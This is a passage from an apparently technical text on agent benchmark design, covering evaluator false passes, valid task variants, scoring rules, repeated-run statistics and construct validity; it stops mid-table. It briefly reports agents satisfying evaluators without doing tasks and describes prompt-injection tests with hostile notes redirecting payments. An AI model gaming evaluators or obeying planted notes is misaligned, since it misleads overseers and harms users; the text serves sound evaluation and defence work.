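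Tasks that every agent passes also need attention. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one kind of task in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and traced this to a fault in the setup. Success rates fell by 10% after they fixed it. But a universal pass or failure is only a reason to investigate. Deleting every task that no agent can do would leave the benchmark with no room to measure better agents.

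Finally, a person should read complete runs, including some that passed, because reading only failures will never uncover a false pass. The sample also has to be large enough. If a reader finds no false pass among 30 randomly chosen passes, almost 10% of all passes could still be false, at the 95% confidence level. At the audit's average of 10.8 minutes per run, reading those 30 would take almost five and a half hours.

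### Paired states in VeriEvolve

Writing wrong end states by hand is slow, and authors tend to choose mistakes that are easy to imagine. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) used language models to write both the test states and the evaluator. They tried this mainly on the 30 file-system tasks from MCPMark, whose expert-written evaluators provided an independent standard.

One model uses a task's instruction and initial state to propose correct end states, plainly wrong ones and near misses. Ordinary code builds these states in copies of the environment. A second model then writes an evaluator and revises it based on the states the evaluator misjudges. The final evaluator must accept at least 90% of the correct states and reject at least 80% of the near misses.

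The 30 new evaluators agreed with MCPMark's evaluators on all 141 generated states, which included 62 near misses. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same family of models wrote both the states and the new evaluators, and had used the states to correct the evaluators. Agents later produced 122 distinct end states that had not been used in this process. The new evaluators agreed with MCPMark's on 113 of them, with three false passes and six false failures. This sample is also selective, because it contains only the states that the new evaluators had scored highest in each round.

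VeriEvolve uses paired states to repair false passes. The software compares a wrong state that the evaluator accepted with a state from a stronger agent, and groups the differences. For each difference that the instruction makes relevant, a model creates two test states. The wrong state $s^-$ contains the difference, and the control $s^+$ does not, while everything unrelated stays the same. A good evaluator $E$ must separate them:

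$$E(s^-)=0,\qquad E(s^+)=1$$

The control is important because an evaluator that rejected everything would classify every wrong state correctly. Before using a pair, the software checks that its two states have the intended labels and differ only in the chosen way.

A revised evaluator replaces the old one only if it meets four conditions:

1. It accepts the stronger agent's state.
2. It rejects every earlier state that caused a false pass.
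3. It keeps its verdicts on all the earlier test states.
4. It gives the correct verdict on the new pairs.

In one task, the agent must reproduce a directory structure and put a placeholder in each of eight empty directories. The first evaluator checked only five of them, so GLM-5.2, the weaker agent, passed despite leaving out the other three. Comparing its result with the stronger agent's revealed the missing directories, and six new test states led to a three-line correction. GLM-5.2 then tried again under the corrected evaluator and produced a state that MCPMark's evaluator also accepted.

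The method removed all three false passes. The other two evaluators had not checked the exact text of some files and a required piece of code. Correcting them did not help GLM-5.2 complete those two tasks.

The researchers also used the evaluators to improve the agents' instructions over repeated rounds. By MCPMark's standard, GLM-5.2 went from solving 6 of the 30 tasks to 18, and Claude from 27 to all 30. The study had no comparison group given the same number of attempts without guidance, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Results on database tasks were weaker. VeriEvolve built evaluators for 18 of 21 tasks, but the agents solved only three of the 15 that went on to the next stage.

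A new benchmark could not copy the whole procedure, because it relied on MCPMark's evaluators both to identify the three false passes and to confirm the stronger agent's states. Li and colleagues considered instead flagging any accepted state that differs from the stronger agent's accepted state. This would have caught all three false passes but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct states. The check is too crude for automatic repairs, but a human reviewer could start with the 13 flagged states instead of reading all 21 and still find all three false passes.

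Each wrong end state from the design review differs from the reference solution in one respect, so the two already form a pair. The author can build more pairs from other valid results. For example, if the contract allows a leftover draft addressed to Priya Shah, the matching wrong state has the same draft addressed to Priya Nair. The evaluator must accept the first and reject the second.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

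Audits in 2026, such as Wang, Li and colleagues' *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that agents could satisfy some benchmarks' evaluators without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that an unintended solution spoils the measurement even if the agent broke no explicit rule, because the score no longer reflects what the evaluator's author meant to test. Task authors need to keep expected answers and grading code where the agent cannot read or change them.

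Answers can also leak by accident. In December 2025, Princeton HAL withdrew one agent's *TAU-bench Airline* results because the demonstration file supplied with the agent contained examples from the test set.

For the design review, the contract, the reference solution and all the test states should be stored outside the simulated workplace. The evaluator should run after the agent has stopped, on copies of the records that the agent cannot edit. Before release, the author can use the agent's tools to search for "Atlas" and "11:00" and confirm that the results contain only seeded records.

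## When a changed task is still the same test

Task authors usually change a task after finishing it. They may reword the request to see whether an agent depends on particular phrases, change the seeded records, plant misleading text, or repair a mistake. People will then compare scores on the changed task with scores on the original. If an agent did worse because the new wording confused it, the comparison shows a weakness in the agent, but it shows nothing about the agent if the new wording asked for something else.

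### Rewording and reseeding

WorkBench gives each template three phrasings with the same correct result. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines two requests as equivalent if the same end state satisfies both, whatever the agent does on the way. Its edits to the requests include substituting synonyms, reordering conditions, adding irrelevant details and changing date formats. On 20 short tasks, agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original requests and 141 of 160 with the most heavily edited ones.

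That drop is evidence of fragility only if every edited request still has the original end state, and even a small edit can change the end state. If "the first hour on Thursday when we're both free" is shortened to "an hour on Thursday when we're both free", the design review has six correct start times, from 11:00 to 16:00, and an evaluator following the old contract would reject five of them. Replacing "Thursday" with "17 September" keeps the same end state but saves the agent the step of working out the date.

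Language models often write the new phrasings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction, including those in τ-bench. A paraphrase can easily lose a condition, so someone should check each one against the expected end state. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) separates seven kinds of edit that preserve meaning from an eighth that may change it and is used as a stress test.

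Whether a reseeded task is still the same test depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *Trace* (2026), an environment for visual reasoning, treats two tasks as the same if they share a structure, a computation, an answer format and a scoring rule, so swapping one colour for another doesn't make a new task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) makes 201 office tasks from 47 templates by varying the people, records and wording, and uses the template as its statistical unit. By these standards, rescheduling a design review is the same kind of task when the colleague and the free hour change. That works for measuring how well agents reschedule meetings in general, but not for testing whether a particular edit misled the agent, because the correct answer has changed too.

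### Four conditions for a valid variant

*What Counts as the Same Task?*, from October 2026, addresses this narrower question. Its main example is an agent that must pay an invoice to payee A. A researcher might edit the invoice or its surroundings in several ways:

- **Add a note that tells the agent to pay B.** The note is hostile, but A is still the right payee. An agent that pays B has failed the original task.
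- **Change the trusted payee from A to B.** The edit is tiny, but an agent that pays B has now done what the record says. The researcher has replaced the task.
- **Disable the usual payment route and leave an approved backup.** A saved sequence of steps may fail, but the agent can still pay A, so the task is the same.

The paper calls its list of what defines a task a contract. If $z$ is the original and $z'$ the edited variant, the variant is valid under contract $C$ when four conditions hold:

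$$\text{Valid}_C(z\to z')=K(z,z')\wedge L_C(z,z')\wedge\text{SameTask}_C(z,z')\wedge F_C(z,z')$$

1. $K$: the variant is well formed, so no required field is missing.
2. $L_C$: the contract permits this kind of edit.
3. $\text{SameTask}_C$: the defining facts, the relations between them and the outcome are unchanged. For the invoice, these include the amount, the currency and the link to payee A.
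4. $F_C$: at least one accepted plan still reaches the original outcome.

This contract is used to check a variant before any agent runs, while an evaluator contract is used to judge a finished run. A hostile note can meet all four conditions and still cause the agent to fail, which is the purpose of the test. But if someone swaps the payee without updating the evaluator contract, the evaluator will still check for a payment to A and will fail an agent that correctly follows the record.

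### How the rule changes the score

The study built 96 tasks in email, payments, calendars and access control, and kept 64 of them for testing. Each task had 28 versions: the original, 13 harmless edits, ten hostile notes, two swaps of a defining fact and two deletions of a required field. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters attempted every version, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a warning that notes are untrusted:

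$$64\times28\times4\times2=14{,}336\text{ runs}$$

The researchers then applied different validity rules to the same stored runs, so any difference in the scores comes from which variants each rule admits.

One common rule is to accept a variant if its text is similar enough to the original. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, and the variant must fall within a maximum distance of the original. Here the researchers set that maximum to accept 95% of the harmless edits to the 32 development tasks.

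With one of the two distance measures tested, the rule admitted 75% to 100% of the swaps, depending on the embedding model, and rejected 24% to 45% of the valid hostile notes. These errors occur because adding a note can change an invoice's text more than replacing one payee's name does, even though only the new name changes the task.

The other measure, with an embedding model called MiniLM, gave these counts of test tasks with at least one successful attack under the ordinary prompt:

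| Rule for admitting variants | Mistral | Granite | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Similar text and the four conditions | 26 | 46 | 64 | 64 |
| The four conditions only | 48 | 61 | 64 | 64 |

Mistral appears vulnerable on 26 of the 64 tasks when swaps, in which the defining fact itself has changed, are excluded. Including swaps raises the count to all 64, because every counted attack on the other 38 tasks was a swap.

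That figure understates Mistral's weakness, because the similarity rule had also excluded 367 of the 640 valid hostile notes. With all 640 included, the count is 48. The rule had produced false vulnerabilities and excluded real ones, and the best single correction is from 64 to 48.

The count for both Qwen models stays at 64 tasks throughout, but a count of tasks can hide the same error. With the first distance measure, 128 of Qwen2.5's 334 apparently successful attacks were swaps. Its task count didn't change because each of the 64 tasks also had a successful valid attack.

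A low attack count doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is secure, either. Mistral completed only 54 of the 64 unedited tasks, and an agent that can't pay invoices may avoid paying the wrong person only because it can't pay anyone. The study therefore reports success on the original tasks alongside the attack counts.

### Saved solutions and editable fields

Rerunning the reference solution on a variant can show that the original outcome is still reachable, but not that the task is unchanged. *What Counts as the Same Task?* tested this check on 96 variants of tasks small enough for a program to search every plan. The reference solution failed on 32 valid variants because the edit had disabled or renamed its usual route, although a backup route still worked. It succeeded on 16 invalid variants that had changed what counted as success, for example by accepting an extra recipient.

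A benchmark may also list a field as editable even though changing it can break the reference solution. AgentDojo, for example, allows inserted text in a Slack channel's identifier. When the researchers allowed edits to that field, the reference solution failed in 40 of 132 cases because its calls no longer pointed to the original channel.

Hostile text must also reach the agent. It appeared in the tool results of only 1,089 of 2,592 AgentDojo runs with a hostile edit. The other 1,503 runs provide no evidence that an agent can read such text and resist it.

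Someone still has to decide what defines the task, because software will also enforce a faulty contract. The researchers wrote three contracts and applied them to the same 192 variants. The contract that accepted only the main route admitted 64 variants, one that also accepted the backup admitted 80, and a deliberately faulty one that ignored the recipient admitted 128.

The study has other limits. Its tasks have clearly labelled facts, which open-ended office work often lacks. Its attacks are fixed and don't adapt to the agent, and its four small models may not represent stronger ones. The researchers also built the swaps on purpose, so the results show that similarity rules can fail badly, but not how often they do in published benchmarks.

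### Repairs to released benchmarks

A repair may be intended to change the expected outcome. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) made a Japanese version of τ-bench and found faults in the original that earlier revisions had missed. They repaired 6 of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 retail tasks, including the task with the wrong flight total of $1,628 and some whose instructions did not specify the payment method.

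These counts are probably too low. The researchers ran every task three times with one model, GLM-5.2, and focused on tasks that failed at least twice. This approach can find false failures, but it will miss most false passes.

The repairs greatly improved strong agents' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5 of 18 runs on the six faulty airline tasks in English, and 14 of 18 on the repaired Japanese versions. The change of language probably doesn't explain the gain, because the model's score on the 41 airline tasks that needed only routine localisation fell from 95.1% in English to 85.4% in Japanese. Several weak models did worse on the repaired tasks, since a correct answer key doesn't help an agent that can't complete the task.

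Localisation can make a task impossible. An agent can often infer an English name from an email address, but it can't infer how a Japanese name is written in kanji. Yano and colleagues added the customer's name to the simulated user's instructions in 22 retail tasks and two airline tasks. Without the names, an accurate translation of these tasks would have failed the fourth condition.

Some repairs create a different task. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* reports that τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the text of the airline policy unchanged. In one task, the expected outcome changed from sending a travel certificate to sending none. In another, the user now asks the agent to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight, a solution that agents previously had to find. The expected result is the same, but the task is easier. Both repairs may be improvements,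 but passing the repaired task doesn't show the same thing as passing the original.

Repair teams can also disagree about the right answer. Cuadron and colleagues corrected a retail task because its answer involved exchanging an item for an identical one, which they say the policy forbids. Yano and colleagues found no such rule in the policy and changed three tasks to allow identical exchanges. On this point, the two repaired benchmarks seem to reward opposite behaviour.

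If a request and its test don't match, the task's author can change either. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two repaired versions of Terminal-Bench 2.0. One, by the AI company Z.ai, adds the test's hidden requirement to the request. The other, Terminal-Bench 2.1, more often relaxes the test to accept any correct solution. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues prefer to relax the test because stating its expectations in the request can give away part of the answer.

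That is a good default when the hidden requirement is arbitrary, but the request should state any requirement that matters to the user. Terminal-Bench 2.1 does this for a database task whose test required the agent to leave the database file unchanged.

### When two versions can be compared

Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions and found nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. But scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and agents moved by up to three places. If one agent's score comes from version 2.0 and another's from 2.1, a gap of ten points could be due entirely to the repairs.

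Adding a constant to the old scores can't correct for the change, because the revision raised some scores and lowered others. The average pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80% after its tests were corrected. On another task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old evaluator had accepted wrong output. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version overall.

Rerunning the old agents on the new version gives the safest comparison. If only the evaluator has changed, a researcher can save money by regrading stored runs, as the October study did. Regrading won't work after a change to the request, the seed, the tools or the time limit, because the agent might have acted differently.

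A researcher can also compare scores on only the unchanged tasks, such as the 61 that Terminal-Bench 2.1 didn't alter. This comparison covers less of the benchmark, and it is valid only if the harness, any simulated user and the scoring rule also stayed the same. Princeton HAL drops the 24 faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them, but a score on the remaining 26 isn't comparable with a score on all 50.

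Changing the scoring rule can affect scores more than any repair to the tasks. τ-bench's software treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retried them, and excluded the run from the score if the fault persisted. Yano and colleagues counted these runs as failures when the agent had caused the fault. With the tasks unchanged, Qwen3.5-4B's airline score fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

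Tasks can also change when nobody edits them. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 12 had drifted because they relied on software packages, websites or other outside resources that changed after release. The researchers recommend numbered releases that record a digital fingerprint of every task, and a public list of changes.

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes versions such as 2-C, in which the number rises when results may no longer be comparable and the letter advances when the way of running the task changes. Two scores with different numbers need one of the checks above before the difference is credited to a better model. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns against assuming that the model has improved.

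### Three edits to the design review

Suppose the author of the design review wants to test how well agents cope with changes to the workplace, and permits new comments on cards, changes to Thursday's calendars and disabled tool operations. Three possible edits give these results:

| Edit | Well formed | Permitted | Same facts and outcome | Can be completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside contractor comments on the open card that the review should be at 15:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
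| Priya Shah's 10:00 meeting moves to 09:00 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The file tool can no longer copy, but it can still read and create files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The contractor's comment is a valid test because the contractor has no say over the meeting, so the right hour is still 11:00. The agent will probably see the comment because it has to find the card, but the author should check the trajectory to confirm that it did. A comment from Priya Shah that she is free only at 15:00 would be different because it would change a fact about her availability, and a sensible agent might well act on it.

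Moving Priya's meeting makes 10:00 the earliest shared hour. The author can update the evaluator contract and keep the result as a new task, but can't count an agent that chooses 10:00 as misled by the edit. Adding a meeting at 15:00 to Priya's calendar would meet all four conditions, since 11:00 would still be the earliest shared hour.

Without the copy operation, the reference solution fails, but the agent can read the short agenda and create a file with the same contents in the Atlas folder, which the evaluator contract accepts. If the author instead disabled the operation that edits calendar events, the agent could move the review only by deleting it and creating another. The office policy forbids that, so no agent could pass the variant without breaking a rule, and the variant would fail the fourth condition.

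## From single runs to a benchmark score

A benchmark's author has to turn thousands of verdicts into a few numbers. The same runs can produce very different scores, depending on how much credit the author gives unfinished tasks and how they combine repeated runs.

### Credit for part of a task

Under ThinkingBox's all-or-nothing rule, an agent that does everything except email Priya scores the same as one that does nothing, though a developer would want to tell the two apart.

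Agent-Diff therefore reports a second score alongside its pass rate. If $h_i$ of the $m_i$ assertions in task $i$'s contract hold, Pysklo and colleagues give the run this many points:

$$s_i=\text{clean}_i\times h_i$$

The factor $\text{clean}_i$ is 0 if the run breaks the closed-world rule and 1 otherwise. The score for a set of $N$ tasks is the sum of the points earned divided by the sum of the points available:

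$$\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_N}{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_N}$$

A task with ten assertions therefore counts ten times as much as a task with one.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, divide each of their 175 tasks into checkpoints, which are worth more points the more they matter to the task. A task's score is

$$P=\frac{r}{2t}+\frac{F}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the number of points earned, $t$ is the number available, and $F$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The second half of the formula is a bonus for finishing, so an agent can't score well by starting many tasks and completing none. The best agent in their results, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. By the formula, it earned an average of about 48% of the points across all tasks, but only about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish.

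Suppose a task has ten assertions, and an agent satisfies eight of them but also deletes a file it should have left alone. The table compares this run with three others. For the last column, each assertion is a checkpoint worth one point, and no checkpoint covers the deleted file.

| Run | All or nothing | Agent-Diff | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten assertions hold | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
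| Eight hold | 0 | 8 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Eight hold, and a file is gone | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Ten hold, and a file is gone | 0 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |

In Agent-Diff, a failed task with ten assertions still counts as zero out of ten in the benchmark score. If the only other task has two assertions and the agent passes it, the pass rate is 50%, but the benchmark score is 2 out of 12, or 17%.

Setting the score to zero is reasonable for a deleted file, but the same penalty is too harsh for a trivial extra change. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, instead weights its checks unequally, so leaking personal information or exceeding a fixed budget lowers the score far more than a cosmetic mistake does. This is more proportionate, but someone has to choose the weights, and an agent may keep much of its score after a serious breach if the task has enough other checks.

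Partial credit also assumes that each part of a task is useful without the rest. If the agent moves the design review but doesn't email Priya, she may arrive on Wednesday to an empty room. The agent would earn three points out of four, although the user might have preferred it to do nothing. Partial scores show developers how far an agent got, but the pass rate better indicates whether someone could rely on the work.

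### One experiment, two conclusions

The choice of score can affect whether a result is conclusive, as it did in Pysklo and colleagues' own experiment. They ran nine models on all 224 tasks, three times without the service's documentation and three times with it in the prompt. Documentation raised the average pass rate by 7.0 ± 2.3 percentage points, and the estimated probability of a real gain was practically 100%. The assertion-weighted score rose by 2.4 points, with a reported probability of 73%, which is inconclusive.

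Their explanation is that documentation helped agents finish simple tasks but did less for the long ones, which carry more weight in the score. For example, a benchmark might have nine tasks with one assertion each and a tenth with 21, for 30 assertions in all. If documentation lets an agent pass three more of the short tasks, the pass rate rises by 30 percentage points but the score by only 10.

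Other changes would have a similar effect. An agent that goes from satisfying nine of ten assertions to all ten gains a whole task in the pass rate but only one assertion in the score. A single unexpected change during the long task would remove all 21 points. When the prompt contained the documentation for all four services, the two measures moved in opposite directions on the tasks for Linear, a project tracker. The pass rate rose by 4.1 points and the average score fell by 4.0, although the fall was also inconclusive.

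The 73% figure may understate the evidence for a higher score, because it equals the plain average of the nine models' separate probabilities, which range from 14% to 100%, rather than the probability that the average gain is above zero. The pass rate's figure can't be the same kind of average, because only six of the nine models individually showed a clear gain. Even so, the gain in score was about a third of the gain in pass rate.

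The two measures also rank models differently. Without documentation, Gemini 3 Flash came third by pass rate and sixth by assertion-weighted score.

### Repeated runs

An agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so many benchmarks run each task several times. Three measures summarise the results:

- **pass@1** is the chance that one run succeeds.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds.
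- **pass^k** is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed.

Researchers who tested code-writing models introduced pass@k, and Yao and colleagues added pass^k in τ-bench because a customer service agent has to succeed consistently. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{c}{n},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

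The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The estimate of pass^k is the share of these groups in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent passes 16 of 20 runs. There are 15,504 groups of five runs, and 4,368 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 28.2%. Since only four runs failed, every group of five contains a success, so pass@5 is 100%.

A simpler estimate of pass^5 is the observed pass rate raised to the fifth power, here $0.8^5$, or 32.8%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this estimate is too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once within a group.

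To score a benchmark, evaluators first make a separate estimate for each task, then average the estimates. The order of these steps matters, as two hypothetical benchmarks with ten tasks each show. In benchmark A, the agent has an 80% chance of passing each task. In benchmark B, it always passes eight tasks and always fails the other two.

| Measure | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
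| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

Someone who knew only the average of 80% and raised it to the fifth power would get 33% for both benchmarks. In practice, the difference is large. A user could give the agent the eight tasks it always passes in B and do the other two by hand, but with A the user would have to check every result.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time. One success is enough only if somebody can recognise it and the failed attempts do no harm. A programmer can test five versions of a function and keep the one that works, but five attempts at the design review could send Priya five emails.

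### ThinkingBox's results

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. The results for five of them show how little pass@1 reveals about consistency:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 128 (25.2%) |
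| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 54 | 38 (7.5%) |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pass rate on a single run, but Opus has nearly twice as many tasks that it passes on every run. GPT-6 Astra is fifth of the 18 models on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Its results resemble benchmark B, since it passes about three quarters of the tasks either on every run or on none. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to benchmark A, since it passes about nine in ten tasks at least once but rarely passes the same task every time.

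With $n=k=20$, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks that the agent passed all 20 times, as in the last column. Li and colleagues used the shortcut for the pass^20 column because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure and so can't separate weak models. The shortcut raises Qwen's figure from 7.5% to 10.93%. Opus's figure equals its strict count, so it seems to have been calculated differently from the others. The five models rank in the same order either way. A smaller $k$, such as 5, would have kept the unbiased estimate informative.

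Opus failed every run on 106 tasks, but those tasks are not necessarily broken. Kimi-K3 failed every run on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 of the 106 in one or more runs.

Using several measures can also show how a model has improved. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on separate tasks, which raised its pass@1 to 60.78%. Milletarì and Kundu found that pass@20 barely changed, while pass^20 went up. The training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. Its observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, although some of those changes will be due to chance.

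An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven, at the 95% confidence level. Faults outside the agent also matter more when a score requires every run to pass. If a simulated user's mistake or an unstable judge spoiled 1% of runs at random, a perfect agent's pass^20 would be about 82%.

All these figures assume that every run of a task starts from the same state. If the software didn't reset the design review after a successful run, the next agent might rightly do nothing and fail because the expected changes were missing from the state diff. If the evaluator checked only the final records, the same agent would pass without doing any work. Either way, one run would affect the next, so 20 runs would no longer be independent attempts at the same task. Both pass@k and pass^k would then depend on the order of the runs.

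### How far a score could be wrong

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a benchmark score varies when each task is run only once. They tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output) on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran the benchmark ten times with each combination, for 60,000 task runs in total. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

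Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results repeatable, because small differences in how computers process a model's calculations can still change a word. In one pair of runs at that setting, the agent's first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. In the first run, the agent then planned to search for a piece of code, searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole folder and solved the task.

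At the study's typical level of variation, reliably detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine benchmark runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

Those numbers apply to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. A claim about coding or office work in general must also allow for the choice of tasks, and running the same tasks again doesn't help with that. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. If a benchmark has $M$ tasks with $n$ runs each, the variance of its average pass rate $\bar p$ is

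$$\text{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{v}{M}+\frac{q}{nM}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the success probability $p$ across tasks, and $q$ is the average across tasks of $p(1-p)$, the variance between runs of the same task. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger population.

In benchmark A, $v=0$ and $q=0.16$, so with 20 runs per task the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 2.8 percentage points. In benchmark B, $v=0.16$ and $q=0$, and the standard error is 12.6 points. More runs per task would make A's score more precise. Every run of a task in B gives the same result, so only more tasks would make B's score more precise.

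A common mistake is to treat every run as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average pass rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the results as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. This mistake would shrink the 95% margin of error from about 14 points to 5, so a small difference between two agents could look like solid evidence that one is better.

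To avoid this, Li and colleagues resample whole tasks. Their software draws 507 tasks at random from the benchmark's 507, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 20 results for each task it draws and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. The intervals for pass@1 are 62.8% to 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.2% to 68.5% for GPT-5.4, so Opus's small lead could easily be due to chance. For pass^20 the intervals are far apart, and Opus is clearly more consistent.

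A comparison between two agents should use the same draw of tasks for both, because a draw with many hard tasks lowers both scores but may hardly change the difference between them. Pysklo and colleagues do this in their documentation experiment, with random weights on the tasks instead of repeated draws. If a benchmark builds several tasks from one template, as WorkBench does, the software should resample whole templates, because an agent that fails one version will often fail the others.

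### Crashed runs and time limits

Some runs end because of system errors. Li and colleagues retry a model request up to five times after certain temporary server faults, and count a run as failed if any system error remains. This rule is simple and nobody can use it to hide failures, but it can make an agent look unreliable when its provider has server problems. The effect is greatest on pass^20, where one crash fails the whole task.

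Excluding crashed runs can be much worse if the agent caused the crash. J-tau's rescoring of Qwen3.5-4B showed that leaving out malformed tool calls and empty replies can make a very weak agent look strong. A fairer rule is to count faults in the agent's output as failures and repeat a run from a fresh seed when the server or test software was at fault. The author should write this rule before seeing any verdicts, limit the number of repeats, and report how many runs each agent lost.

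Limits on time and length also affect the score. Pysklo and colleagues stop a run after 40 turns or eight minutes, and mark it as failed if it exceeds the model's context window. A turn limit is the same for every agent, but how much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on the speed of the provider's servers. If speed is not part of the test, the time limit should be long enough to stop only agents that are stuck.

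The specification should also state what happens to a run that reaches a limit. In ThinkingBox, the software records why each run ended and applies the usual checks to every run, so an agent that has already made the right changes can pass even if it never ends the conversation properly.

### What a results table should state

A reader needs enough information to work out what each number means and whether it is comparable with another. For every agent, the table or its notes should give:

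- the versions of the benchmark, model and harness, and the models that played the user and judged the text;
- the number of tasks, and the number of runs per task;
- pass@1 with a confidence interval, and whether the interval allows for the choice of tasks or only for variation between runs;
- pass^k, with the value of $k$ and the estimator;
- the number of tasks that the agent always passed and never passed;
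- the limits on time and turns, and the number and treatment of crashed runs.

If the table includes a partial score, it should give the formula and keep the score separate from the pass rate. A column for each agent's cost is also useful. In Agent-Diff, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost 22 cents per run and scored 49.3, while DeepSeek V3.2 cost 3 cents and scored 88.1. Princeton University's agent reliability tracker shows that the amount of text agents process varies widely between runs, so the table should give a range with any average cost.

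Developers also need results for each task and each assertion. Suppose an agent fails the design review in six of 20 runs. If it forgot to email Priya all six times, one change to its instructions may fix the problem. Six unrelated mistakes would give the same pass rate but be much harder to correct.

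## What a score supports

A results table may say that an agent passed 80% of a benchmark's office tasks. A manager who reads it wants to know whether the agent can do the office's work. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The evaluator's verdicts are right.
2. An agent needs the claimed ability to pass the tasks.
3. The tasks represent the work.
4. The test conditions resemble those in which people will use the agent.

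Audits have found wrong verdicts, but even if the first claim is true, any of the others can still be false. An agent may move the design review correctly because it remembers the calendar's operations from training, but fail with a calendar it has never seen. It may reschedule meetings well but take poor minutes. Or it may handle a dozen seeded events but fail with a real calendar.

### Construct validity

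All three premises concern construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology. Psychologists can't observe a personality trait directly to check a questionnaire against it, so they had to find other ways to justify their tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were a capability. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on one set of problems matters to them only as evidence of that.

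*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of a claim based on a score, not of the test itself. For example, a high score on rescheduling tasks can be good evidence that an agent can reschedule meetings but poor evidence that it can run an office.

Benchmark authors often leave this step out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language model benchmarks of all kinds. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate.

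### Ability or familiarity

Agent-Diff's tasks for Box contain a natural experiment on the second premise. In July 2025, Box introduced operations for managing "hubs", which are shared collections of files. Most of the nine models that Pysklo and colleagues tested had finished training by then, so they could not have learned the new operations. They had probably seen plenty of code that used Box's older operations on files and folders. Pysklo and colleagues compared how much documentation in the prompt helped with each kind of task:

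| | Hub tasks | Other Box tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 13 | 35 |
| Average score without documentation | 54.1 | 73.1 |
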